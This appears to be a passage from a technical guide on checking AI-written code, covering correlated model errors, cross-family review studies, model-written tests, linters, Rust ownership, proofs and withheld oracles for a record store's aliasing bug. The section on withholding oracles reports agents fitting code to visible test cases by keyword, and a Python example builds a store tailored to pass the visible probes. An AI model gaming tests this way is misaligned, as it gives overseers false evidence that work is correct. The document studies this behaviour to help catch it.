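Liu inspected the six and found that two were correct answers in a format the grader did not recognise. In one, the models had written "1, 2, and 4" where the key had "1, 2, 4". Liu counts the other four as real errors, though in one the models gave the right quantity per mole when the key gave it per gram. In another, all four models made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Liu attributes all four errors, which resemble the circle error in the launch program, to conventions or rules of thumb that the models share.

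Liu reports no unanimous errors in 530 mathematics problems, but a table in the same paper gives a rate of 0.4 per cent for MATH-500, or two of its 500 problems. For OlympiadBench, a harder set of 674 problems, the rate is 4 per cent, or about 27 problems, which is higher than the rate for science.

Liu also derives a formula for the floor. In its simplest form, for a panel of M models, it is:

Floor = sᴹ × E[θᴹ]

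Here θ is the chance that a model gets a particular problem wrong, and s is the chance that a wrong answer is the one other mistaken models tend to give. The first factor makes the floor much smaller when wrong answers vary. The second extends Eckhardt and Lee's E[θ²] from two programs to M. On probe 3 both faulty stores return the same record, so s is 1. If each of four models had a 50 per cent chance of writing one of those two stores, all four would agree on the wrong record about 6 per cent of the time. If the chance were 90 per cent, they would agree on it about 66 per cent of the time.

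Liu's one experiment on comparing programs used 164 short Python problems from HumanEval+. The panel's programs behaved identically on 147 of them, and the chosen program passed the held-out tests on 95.2 per cent of those and failed on about seven. On the 17 problems where the programs differed, about eight of the chosen programs failed. So nearly half of the failures were on problems where the comparison found no difference. The comparison used only about 24 inputs per problem on average, so other inputs might have revealed a difference on some of the seven.

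## Does a tester or reviewer from another family help?

Comparing programs cannot expose a mistake they all contain, but a reviewer who reads the contract might find it. Developers sometimes give this job to a model from another family, hoping it does not share the builder's misreading. But switching families changes more than the reviewer's training. The new model may be better or worse at finding faults, and it usually starts with a fresh context, which a second instance of the builder's model could also have.

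A reviewer's independence needs to be separated from its ability, as an invented example shows. Suppose a fresh instance of the model that wrote the shallow store repeats the misreading in 70 per cent of its reviews and finds the fault in the other 30 per cent. A weaker model from another family does not share the misreading, but it thinks of nested lists in only 20 per cent of its reviews. The weaker model is more independent but is the worse choice for a single review. With two reviews, the better choice depends on how often both reviews miss the fault together. One review from each model would find the fault 44 per cent of the time if their misses were independent (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). Two reviews from the model that wrote the store would find it 51 per cent of the time if their misses were independent, but only 30 per cent if they always missed it together.

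### Claude and GPT-5.5 review each other's programs

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 medium and hard contest problems to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model wrote a program for every problem, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and had to return a complete final program. Hidden tests were used to check whether that program was correct.

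| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Failures fixed | Successes broken | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 (71.6%) | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | 0.001 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | 0.022 |
| Claude | None | 106 (91.4%) | – | – | – |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | 0.046 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | 1.000 |

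Each p-value compares a reviewed set with the same writer's unreviewed drafts. The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the problems on which the two results differ, and are corrected for the number of comparisons.

Scores rose by 18.1 percentage points when Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts and fell by 8.6 when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's. GPT-5.5's drafts also improved when GPT-5.5 reviewed them. The comparison between the two reviewers of GPT-5.5's drafts is the most direct evidence on changing families, and Claude finished six programs ahead. The published results include no significance test for that difference, and Claude was also a much stronger programmer than GPT-5.5.

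Claude's own failures are more informative about blind spots, although there were only ten of them. GPT-5.5 and Claude each fixed three. If Claude had many blind spots that GPT-5.5 lacked, GPT-5.5 should have fixed more. The main difference between the two reviewers was that GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106 correct programs, while Claude broke only three. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with a rewrite that failed the hidden tests.

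Ability explains these results at least as well as family does. With Claude's reviews, GPT-5.5's drafts reached 104 passes. Claude achieved two more by writing the programs itself, at roughly half the cost per problem. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the direction of the review from the gap in ability. In a direct comparison, the difference between the two mixed pairings was not significant after correction (p = 0.144).

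The prompt may have made the harm worse, because it asked for a full program every time and had no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changing. In at least one of the 26 fixes, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the evaluator from reading the code. Contest problems are also a limited guide to aliasing, because a typical contest program turns one input into one output, and no caller later edits an object that the program has stored.

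### A fresh session compared with a different model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tried to separate the effect of a fresh context from that of a different model. Song used 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all and then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Claude reviewed the items in the session that had produced them and in fresh sessions. The other reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash.

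An automatic matcher compared the reviewers' findings with the planted errors. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. In the table, every reviewer except Claude in its original session saw only the item.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, original session | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, fresh session | 27.1% | 28.6% |
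| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 27.0% |

A fresh session improved Claude's F1 score by 1.5 points, which was not significant (p = 0.26). The difference is hard to interpret because the reviewer in the fresh session also could not see the original request. A second review by Claude in the original session was clearly worse, with an F1 score of 21.7 per cent.

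None of the reviewers from other families differed significantly from a fresh Claude session, though, as Song notes, this does not prove they were equally good. Flash scored about the same as Claude in its original session, and scored only 24.0 per cent when it also saw the request. So a developer who replaces a capable reviewer with a cheap model from another company may gain nothing.

The case for another model is stronger when two reviews are combined. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7 per cent), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7 per cent), a significant difference after correction (p = 0.006). But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 items where all the reviews had worked, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference of 4.1 points (95 per cent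 interval −2.1 to 10.3, p = 0.184). Much of the mixed pair's 14-point gain over two Claude reviews could therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

The two models found partly different errors. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. If their findings had been independent, they would have shared about 24 and found about 96 between them. They both missed the same 65 errors, about 11 more than expected under independence. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern.

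Two fresh Claude sessions shared 52.2 per cent of the errors that either had found, and a fresh Claude session shared 59.9 per cent with an original one. A fresh Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session shared 46.1 per cent. Changing the context therefore did not seem to change which errors Claude found, while changing the model had a modest effect. These figures are descriptive, and the overlap can also be lower because one session found more errors than the other.

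The scoring may have favoured the other models. Two-thirds of Claude's fresh reviews in the main comparison were in English, while most of the other reviews were in Korean. The matcher relied partly on keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Claude's three runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best of them. Across runs, mixed pairs still found more errors (44.7 to 56.7 per cent) than Claude-only pairs (30.0 to 42.7 per cent).

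On code alone, a fresh Claude session had the highest F1 score, at 40.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 37.2 per cent when given the request and 29.8 per cent without it. The other models did better on the tutorials. Song did not test these differences for significance.

For aliasing, the bigger problem is that Claude planted the errors deliberately rather than making them unknowingly. A model that wrongly believes a shallow copy is independent might write a shallow store and then miss the fault in review, yet it could find a missing null check that it had planted on instruction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a model from another family would find errors that the builder made unknowingly.

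### Tests written by another model

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that models made themselves. Its 73 tasks involved programs written for older versions of Python, Node.js or SQLite, and most of these programs needed repair after an upgrade. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and qwen3.6-35b-a3b chose repairs from a menu of code fragments.

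Each model also wrote test inputs from the requirement and the release notes. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old software, so a tester could not get them wrong, but it could fail to choose an input that reveals a defect.

All four models had written at least one valid test for 21 of the tasks in the comparison. The researchers ran each model's tests on every model's wrong repairs for those tasks. The table gives the share of wrong repairs that passed and would have been released.

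| Tests written by | GPT-5.6-luna's repairs | gpt-oss-20b's repairs | Qwen3-8B's repairs | qwen3.6's repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.000 | 0.125 | 0.157 | 0.021 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.200 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.400 | 0.179 | 0.143 | 0.106 |
| qwen3.6 | 0.400 | 0.214 | 0.157 | 0.234 |

On average, tests let through 16.1% of wrong repairs when the same model had written the tests and the repair, and 18.7% when different models had. This is evidence against the idea that a model's tests are especially likely to miss its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues made the comparison after seeing their other results and treat the finding only as a hypothesis.

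The "different model" average also includes pairs of models from the same developer, so it does not measure different families. Recalculating from the table gives 0.147 for different models from the same developer and 0.206 for models from different developers. On these figures, tests from an outside family were the least useful.

That ordering depends heavily on GPT-5.6-luna. Its tests caught all of its own wrong repairs, while the other models' tests missed 20 to 40 per cent of them. Excluding GPT-5.6-luna from the comparison reverses it, with a release rate of 0.215 for a model's own tests and 0.156 for another model's. A similar calculation on the full set of test tasks gives 0.260 and 0.246. The data do not support a firm claim in either direction.

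The choice of test writer made a larger difference. Averaged across the four sets of repairs, GPT-5.6-luna's tests released 8 per cent of the wrong repairs, and the other writers' tests released between 19 and 25 per cent. In a separate run on the full set, GPT-5.6-luna's tests released 8 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's wrong repairs, compared with 34 per cent for gpt-oss-20b's own tests, even though both models came from the same company. But a model that was better at repair was not always better at testing. The larger Qwen model repaired many more programs correctly than Qwen3-8B, yet its tests released slightly more wrong repairs on the 21 shared tasks.

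Models also differed in how often they wrote valid tests. GPT-5.6-luna wrote at least one for 71 of the 73 tasks, and Qwen3-8B for only 30. A task without a valid test had only the ordinary inputs that came with it, so a model that often wrote invalid tests would look like a poor source of independent checks regardless of its family. Limiting the comparison to shared tasks removes most of this problem, though GPT-5.6-luna still wrote more tests per task.

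One well-chosen input was more useful than most of the models' own tests. For each task, the researchers used the release notes to write a single edge input aimed at the behaviour that had changed. Testing with ordinary inputs released 41.0 per cent of all the wrong repairs on the menu, and adding the edge input cut this to 6.5 per cent. The table shows the results of the models' 456 repair attempts under each arrangement.

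| Model | Wrong repairs released with ordinary inputs | With its own tests added | With the edge input added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98 | 80 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71 | 47 | 8 |
| qwen3.6 | 49 | 30 | 7 |

The models had access to the added inputs during repair, so the improvement includes both better repairs and better checking. After correction for multiple comparisons, the reductions from the edge input were statistically significant for all three models, but those from the models' own tests were not.

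The researchers had an advantage, because they knew the tasks and kept only edge inputs that made the unrepaired program fail. But GPT-5.6-luna came close to their result using only the requirement and release notes, without seeing the program. Its inputs, up to three per task, allowed 7.0 per cent of the possible wrong repairs to be released. As with Haeri and Ghelichi's specification-based tests, it helped to turn a written rule into a test that exercised it. Probe 3 is the equivalent of the edge input for the record store, and it is equally useful whoever writes it.

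An edge input can still miss a large share of wrong programs. When models wrote whole programs instead of choosing from a menu, the share of gpt-oss-20b's wrong programs that passed fell from 51.7 to 11.4 per cent with an edge input. For GPT-5.6-luna, which wrote few wrong programs, the share fell only from 71.3 to 48.1 per cent. These figures cover only wrong programs that ran cleanly on an ordinary input.

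### Measurement errors that look like family effects

A difference between two reviewers can come from the software that runs them. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write tests for five Python modules. A mutation tool listed the deliberate code changes those tests missed, and a critic, either Claude Sonnet 5 again or OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, wrote more tests to catch them.

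An early analysis found 217 changes that only the arrangement with the GPT critic had caught, and none that only the arrangement with the Claude critic had caught (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). However, the software limited Claude's replies to 16,000 tokens and set no such limit for GPT. Claude wrote longer replies, so the limit cut some of them off. The software then rejected the incomplete tests and recorded that the critic had caught nothing. There was no error message, and nobody noticed the problem until a reviewer of the finished analysis asked why those replies had failed.

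After Otterson raised the limit and repeated the affected runs, the result was five changes to none, with p = 0.0625. This smaller difference does not show that the critics were equally good. Of the original 217 changes, 32 came from a module where Claude caught just as many once its replies were complete. The other 185 came from a module that was left out of the comparison because it had no valid repeat run. On three of the four remaining modules, both arrangements caught nearly everything, so there was almost no room for a difference.

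The experiment also had a problem with random variation, because each arrangement began with a newly generated set of tests. When Claude wrote five sets for one module, they caught between 29 and 45 of its 69 changes. In a second experiment, both critics therefore started from the same saved tests, with five repetitions for each of four modules.

This time the GPT critic caught a larger share of the remaining changes, by an average of 0.178 (95 per cent interval 0.039 to 0.347). The two critics tied in half of the 20 repetitions. Of the GPT critic's 66 extra catches, 39 came from one repetition in which Claude's first reply broke a formatting rule and its second hit the new limit of 32,000 tokens. Without that repetition, the advantage is 0.129, and under a stricter calculation the interval runs from 0.004 to 0.345.

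Some real difference between the families may remain. On one module, the Claude critic caught five of the ten remaining changes in every repetition, even when the software accepted all its replies, while the GPT critic caught all ten in four of five repetitions. But Otterson presents the final estimate as a comparison of two complete set-ups, including the models, the providers' services and the surrounding software. The models had similar prices but were not matched for ability. Both critics also received a list of the changes they had to catch, so the experiment does not show whether a model from another family would think of an overlooked fault unprompted.

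Repeated runs can also make a small sample look larger than it is. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) used reviewers from two families, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, to look for planted defects in eight files. In two arrangements, the reviewers revised their own findings in a second round. They could see the other family's findings in one of these arrangements but not in the other. Each arrangement ran three times per file, giving 24 results from eight files.

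Reviewers found the planted defect in 14 of the 24 runs with a single round of review. With two rounds, they found it in 18 runs when they could see each other's findings and in 22 when they could not. Kwon had expected sharing to help. The opposite result was not significant (p = 0.245, or 0.500 after allowing for repeated runs).

The gap between 22 and 14 looked more convincing, with p = 0.017. But that calculation wrongly treats the 24 runs as independent. Three runs on the same file tended to succeed or fail together. When Kwon treated each file as one unit, the p-value rose to 0.0625. The same change raised the p-value for a comparison between the shared-findings arrangement and an outside review tool from 0.019 to 0.109. After a further correction for making four comparisons, the lowest p-value was 0.25.

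Run-to-run variation accounted for most of the gap. Both two-round arrangements used the same first-round prompts, but one found 15 defects in that round and the other found 20. The second round added three and two respectively, all in the same file. So six of the eight extra detections behind the apparently significant result came from the first round.

In Kwon's final result, sharing another family's findings had no detectable effect, but a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Kwon calculates that an experiment with eight files would reliably detect a difference only if one arrangement won on about 80 per cent of them, and that a better one would need 12 to 25 files. Running the same eight more often would not help much. Chen and colleagues' table of test writers has a similar weakness. Each model attempted every task in eight variations, so a few difficult tasks could account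 for many of the wrong repairs.

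## Can types, static analysis or proof find the defect instead?

A tester or reviewer has to think of the nested list to catch the defect, but a compiler or checking tool applies its rules whether or not anyone does, and regardless of how the builder read the contract. If such rules caught every aliasing defect, nobody would need a withheld oracle to find them.

### What a linter can see

A linter looks for suspicious patterns in source code without running it. Astral's *mutable-argument-default (B006)* describes a rule in Ruff, the company's Python linter, that flags mutable objects used as default arguments. The rule would flag `tags=[]` in the `new_record` helper without any test or expected answer. Astral's *function call in default argument* describes another rule, which covers defaults such as `tags=make_tags()`. Python makes that call only once, so all calls that use the default share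 the result.

Both rules skip parameters annotated with an immutable type. Python doesn't enforce annotations at runtime, so a wrong annotation can keep Ruff from reporting the fault, though a separate type checker may detect the wrong annotation.

The usual repair satisfies the linter but may leave a different alias:

```python
def new_record(name, tags=None):
    if tags is None:
        tags = []
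    return {"name": name, "tags": tags}
```

Callers who pass no tags now get a new list each time, but a caller who passes a list still shares it with the new record. If the record is meant to be independent of the caller's list, the function should store `list(tags)`, but nothing in the code shows whether that is the intent.

A linter could also recognise `[[0] * 8] * 8`, because the whole mistake is in one expression and hardly anyone wants a board whose rows are all the same list. The shallow store is harder to flag, because `copy.copy(record)` is correct in many programs and a rule against it would raise many false alarms. A more thorough static analysis could trace which objects each variable may refer to and report that the store and its caller share the `tags` list. But it would report the same sharing in a store whose contract promised live records, where sharing is the intended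 behaviour.

### Making the data immutable

Astral also recommends immutable data structures, which remove the need to find the defect. If a record and everything inside it are immutable, the no-copy store meets the contract because the stored value cannot change later.

The protection must cover every nested object. Python's frozen dataclasses stop a program from reassigning a field, but a list inside one can still grow, as it can inside a tuple. A read-only view is weaker still. `MappingProxyType` blocks changes made through the wrapper, but any code that holds the original dictionary can still change it, and the change appears in the view. The record store's contract also allows ordinary lists and dictionaries, so somebody would have to change the contract or convert every record as it enters the store. A builder who believes that `.copy()` separates two records might convert only the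 outer layer.

### Ownership in Rust

The programming language Rust restricts sharing through its type system. *AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rules. Every value has exactly one owner, and assigning it to another variable moves the ownership, so the old variable becomes unusable. Code can also borrow a value, which means using it through a reference without owning it. At any one time a value may have several read-only borrows or a single mutable one, but not both.

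Suppose a Rust version of the record store keeps tags in an ordinary vector, Rust's growable list, and `put` takes ownership of the record. Probe 3 then doesn't compile, because the caller no longer owns the record when it tries to append "vip". A caller that wants to keep the record can pass `record.clone()`, which duplicates the vector and its strings. With these types, it isn't easy to make a shallow copy by mistake.

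Rust also lets programs share mutable data deliberately. `Rc` is a pointer that allows several owners, and `RefCell` allows changes through a shared reference by checking the borrowing rule while the program runs. Together they bring the defect back:

```rust
#[derive(Clone)]
struct Record {
    name: String,
    tags: Rc<RefCell<Vec<String>>>,
}

store.put("r1", record.clone());
record.tags.borrow_mut().push("vip".to_string());
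```

Here `clone` copies the pointer to the tags, not the tags, so the stored record also gains "vip". The compiler accepts this. `RefCell` stops the program only if a mutable borrow overlaps with another borrow, and the append finishes before the program reads the stored record. A program with several threads would use `Mutex`, which *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) gives as the idiomatic choice for shared compound data. A mutex lets only one thread access the data at a time, but each thread still sees the others' changes.

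### How models respond to the compiler

Models often break these rules at first. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) reports that leading models reliably write valid Rust syntax, and that most of their compilation errors involve safety rules, particularly ownership and borrowing. The compiler detects the violation, but the model still has to choose a repair. For the record store, cloning the vector and wrapping it in `Rc` and `RefCell` would both remove the error, but only cloning satisfies the contract. *AdaTrans*, a system that translates C into Rust, gives the model repair templates for ownership errors that suggest, among other patterns, reference counting with `Rc`. This is good general advice, but following it could replace a compiler error with an aliasing defect.

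A model can also avoid the check by marking code as `unsafe`, which lets it use raw pointers that the borrowing rules don't track. Liu and colleagues' measurements don't show models doing this often, although they write that models "frequently resort to unsafe blocks or raw pointers" when the compiler rejects their code. When OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translated 104 contest programs from C without any repair, 1.05 per cent of the files contained an unsafe block, compared with 1.19 per cent for the full *AdaTrans* system. The translator c2rust, which uses no language model, produced unsafe blocks in every file.

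The low rate may not hold for larger systems, since short contest programs seldom need raw pointers. Compiling was also a poor sign of correctness, because 57 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's translations compiled but only 25 per cent gave the right outputs.

Counting unsafe code can understate the risk. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) describes a translation tool that removed the `unsafe` marker from a function but kept the raw-pointer operation inside. The function looked safer, but its callers no longer had any warning that a bad pointer could cause memory errors.

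A much larger example is Bun, a JavaScript runtime that its developers moved from Zig to Rust with Anthropic's Claude. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about 4 per cent of the roughly 780,000 lines of new code are in unsafe blocks. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.) Most of the blocks are a single line that handles a pointer from C++ or calls a C library. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), labelled as AI-generated, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and judged that about 9,300 could become safe code. It traces two-thirds of them to performance, the line-by-line port and the boundary with other languages, so most are not attempts to silence the compiler.

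In one case, Rust code that compiled cleanly passed a C library a pointer to an object and then freed the object while the library was still using it. Rust's compiler could not track the library's copy of the pointer. A separate Claude instance found the bug by reading the code change.

Unsafe blocks are easy to find by searching for the `unsafe` keyword. Searching for `Rc` and `RefCell` is less useful because many correct programs share data on purpose.

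### The property a proof would need

A formal proof can cover every possible record and every sequence of calls, which no test suite can. But it establishes only the properties in its specification. For the record store, the missing property is a form of non-interference, namely that later changes to the caller's object must not change the stored value.

Let val(r) be the full contents of a record r at a given moment, including everything nested inside it, and let S(k) be the value stored under key k. A round-trip specification requires only that, immediately after `put(k, r)`:

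S(k) = val(r)

Non-interference adds a condition for every change c that the caller later makes to r or to anything inside it:

S(k) after c = S(k) before c

The same condition must hold for changes to any record that `get` returns.

All three versions of the store pass probe 1 and satisfy the round-trip condition for every possible record, so proving that condition alone would not reveal the defect even in the no-copy store.

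A verifier doesn't have to examine every later change separately. Let M(x) be the set of mutable objects that a program can reach from x. It is enough to prove that, when `put` returns:

M(stored record) ∩ M(r) = ∅

This condition requires that the two records share no mutable object. The proof fails for the shallow store because both records hold the same `tags` list. A matching condition for `get` covers returned records.

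Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, argue that proofs are a stronger oracle than tests, but accept that a specification can fail to capture what people wanted. They wrote formal specifications for six real bugs that Python projects' own tests had missed. One bug was in a function meant to find rearrangements of a list that leave no item in its original place. The function compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original. A one-line specification distinguished the faulty version from the repaired one.

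These specifications came from bug reports, so somebody had already noticed each fault. The researchers also chose these six for clarity from about 20 attempts. Each specification covers only the property that the bug broke, so a function that rejected every rearrangement would satisfy the specification above.

Proofs can also be hard to produce. In the same work, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for 189 small tasks in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved 29 of them correct. Another 113 passed their tests and most were probably correct, but the model found neither a proof nor a counterexample for them. The tasks used pure functions, which don't change objects in place, so the results are weak evidence of how well models would prove non-interference for a store.

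### When the builder writes the specification

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when one model writes both the specification and the program. The benchmark has 400 tasks, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model receives a short requirement and a function signature, writes a formal specification, and then writes a program to satisfy it. A verifier checks the program against that specification. A separate automatic procedure checks whether the specification implies each item on a hidden, manually curated list of requirements.

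DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code, Qwen3.6-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 each attempted every task. The table averages their published results without any repair.

| Language | Proved against the model's own specification | Proved, and the specification covered every requirement | Proved against the curated specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 56.3% | 16.8% | 78.0% |
| Java | 81.5% | 47.0% | 94.8% |
| Rust | 71.8% | 49.0% | 83.3% |
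| Python | 74.5% | 63.0% | 91.8% |
| All | 71.0% | 43.9% | 86.9% |

Of the 1,136 programs that the verifier accepted under the models' own specifications, 433 had a specification that missed at least one requirement. The rate was highest in C, at 158 of 225 accepted programs. The C tasks include pointers and aliasing, but the published results don't report those tasks separately.

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because the curated specifications covered every requirement by design. The share of tasks with a program proved against the full requirements rose from 44 to 87 per cent when somebody else supplied the specification. The models could often write and prove the right program once they had an exact specification, much as Haeri and Ghelichi's testers did well once they had the rules.

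Getting more programs through the verifier did little to fix incomplete specifications. Using the verifier's error messages to repair DeepSeek's C programs raised the number accepted from 34 to 60, but the number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11. The specification stayed fixed during repair, so repair could not add a missing requirement. When the models listed the requirements and reviewed their own specifications first, average coverage of the requirements rose from 72 to 78 per cent. However, fewer programs passed the verifier, and the share that both passed and had a complete specification rose by less than two percentage points.

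The gap reflects more than misreading. Where a short requirement left a detail open, the benchmark's reference specification settled it, so a model could lose credit for a detail it was never given. The scoring may also depend on how a specification is written. In one Rust task, a single equation describing the changed vector earned credit for two of three requirements. Stating the length and the unchanged elements separately earned credit for all three, although a correct equation would imply both. Qian and colleagues also warn that changing the specification changes how hard the proof is. Some curated specifications were harder to satisfy because they required protection against arithmetic overflow.

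One C task shows how a specification can miss an alias. A function adds the number at pointer b to the number at pointer a. Claude Sonnet 5's original specification required the result at a to be the sum of the two old values, and the verifier accepted the program. A revised specification also required the number at b to stay the same, and the verifier could not prove that the program met it. If both pointers point to the same integer, with value 3, the function changes it to 6. This is the sum of the two old values, as the original specification required, but the number at b has also changed.

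The benchmark counts this as a failure caused by the longer specification, but the failed proof showed that somebody has to decide whether callers may pass the same pointer twice. The original specification already covered both items on the curated list, so full marks didn't require that decision.

### Which defects depend on intent

A tool can find an aliasing defect by itself if the language forbids the sharing, or if correct programs almost never contain such sharing. Otherwise, the tool needs information about what the program is meant to do.

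| Defect | What can detect it | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mutable default argument | Linter | How Python evaluates defaults |
| Grid made of one repeated row | Linter rule for that expression | How Python multiplies lists |
| Overlapping regions given to `memcpy` | Memory checker while the program runs | The C standard |
| Conflicting borrows in safe Rust | Compiler | The borrowing rules |
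| No-copy or shallow record store | Test, review or proof that requires independence | The store's contract |
| Rust record with shared tags | Test, review or proof that requires independence | The store's contract |

Types can enforce part of a contract. If the person who specifies a Rust store requires each record to own an ordinary vector of strings, the compiler will reject a version that puts the tags behind `Rc` and `RefCell`. But a builder that chooses the types can choose shared ones, and the program will still compile. Python's built-in types can't express this ownership requirement, so for the original record store somebody has to state that the nested lists must be separate.

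## What does an independent oracle add, and why withhold it?

Once someone has stated that nested lists must be separate, a tester can turn that rule into an oracle. A pass is stronger evidence that the code is correct if the oracle is independent of the builder and withheld from it, though an oracle can have either property without the other. Independence keeps the builder's misunderstanding out of the expected answers, and withholding stops the builder from fitting its code to the checks.

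Suppose a tester who understands the record store's contract writes the four probes and leaves them in the builder's workspace. This oracle is independent but not withheld. The builder notices that the nested list in the probes is always called `tags`, and writes this:

```python
class TagsOnlyStore(NoCopyStore):
    def _copy(self, record):
        result = dict(record)
        if "tags" in result:
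            result["tags"] = list(result["tags"])
        return result

    def put(self, key, record):
        self._data[key] = self._copy(record)

    def get(self, key):
        return self._copy(self._data[key])
```

The store passes all four probes, but it would still share a nested address dictionary with its caller because it copies only the list that the probes happened to use.

Coding agents sometimes fit their work to visible cases. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents on building and improving other AI agents. In one part of the benchmark, 14 of 25 runs produced agents fitted to the visible cases. Two DeepSeek models wrote agents that recognised the visible types of task by keyword and followed a prepared plan for each. These agents' scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.2 and 15.1 on the held-out ones.

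An oracle can also be withheld without being independent. The test that wrongly expected "vip" among the stored tags would be just as wrong if a second instance of the model had written it and hidden it from the builder. Hiding Canedo's original holding-pattern test wouldn't have helped either, because its expected width came from the simulator.

### Where the expected answers can come from

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviewed 83 studies and classified each oracle by what a tester could cite to defend its verdict. Two assertions with identical text can be classified differently, because one may encode a written requirement and the other only a model's guess. Just over half of the studies used oracles that worked without a specification.

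Mughal and Bilal rank the kinds of oracle that are themselves programs. They consider an independently developed reference the strongest, followed by a comparison among existing programs, then agreement among programs from one model. They base this ranking on argument rather than measured error rates, and they accept that a well-tested reference program can be better than a faulty specification.

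Every source can still share some error with the builder.

| Source of expected answers | Error it could share with the builder |
|---|---|
| Trusted reference program | A misreading that both authors made, or a fault in a library that both programs use |
| Original of a translated program | The original's own bugs, which a faithful translation repeats |
| Published standard | The same misreading of an unclear sentence |
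| Stated property | A gap in the rule, or a rule taken from the faulty code |
| Tests people write from the requirements | A case that neither the people nor the builder considered |

One advantage of a published standard is that its authors never saw the builder's code. For example, Canedo used published speeds and turning rules to repair the holding-pattern test. The payment provider's sandbox gave Dubray a similar outside check.

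A stated property may be correct but incomplete. Canedo's simulator once flew an aircraft around a correctly shaped holding pattern 8.5 nautical miles from the point it was supposed to circle. The property tests passed because they checked the order of the turns and straight sections but not the aircraft's position.

Tests written by people can also miss faults. *Research Update*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' own tests for those tasks, which it could not see, 38 per cent of the time. Reviewers read 15 of its submissions and found none ready to merge, often because they lacked tests or documentation. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but one of those four still had a fault in its core function. The model dates from early 2025, so its pass rate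 is a poor guide to current agents.

### An oracle for the record store

To test both clauses of the store's contract, an oracle needs its own snapshot of the saved value that later changes can't alter. The version below stores the snapshot as JSON text, which is immutable, so the snapshot shares no mutable data with the store or the caller. The oracle also avoids `copy` and `deepcopy`, so a tester's mistake about those functions can't affect it.

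```python
import json
import random

def snapshot(record):
    return json.dumps(record, sort_keys=True)

def make_value(rng, depth):
    kind = rng.choice(["number", "text", "list", "dict"]) if depth else "number"
    if kind == "list":
        return [make_value(rng, depth - 1) for _ in range(rng.randint(0, 3))]
    if kind == "dict":
        return {name: make_value(rng, depth - 1) for name in rng.sample("pqrs", 2)}
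    return rng.randint(0, 99) if kind == "number" else "x"

def containers(value):           # every list and dictionary in a record
    if isinstance(value, dict):
        parts = list(value.values())
    elif isinstance(value, list):
        parts = value
    else:
        return []
    return [value] + [c for part in parts for c in containers(part)]

def change(rng, record):         # alter one of them in place
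    target = rng.choice(containers(record))
    if isinstance(target, list):
        target.append(rng.random())
    else:
        target["changed"] = rng.random()

def check(store, rng):
    record = {field: make_value(rng, 3) for field in "abc"}
    for _ in range(2):
        change(rng, record)                          # before put
        expected = snapshot(record)
        store.put("r1", record)
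        change(rng, record)                          # after put, before get
        returned = store.get("r1")
        assert snapshot(returned) == expected
        change(rng, returned)                        # after get
        assert snapshot(store.get("r1")) == expected
```

A tester would call `check` with a new store and a new random seed each time. The loop puts the same record twice with changes in between, which would expose a store that ignores a record it has already received.

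Taking the same kind of snapshot in probes 3 and 4 shows what the oracle adds to a comparison between stores.

| Probe | Tags from the no-copy store | Tags from the shallow store | Tags in the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | new, vip | new, vip | new |
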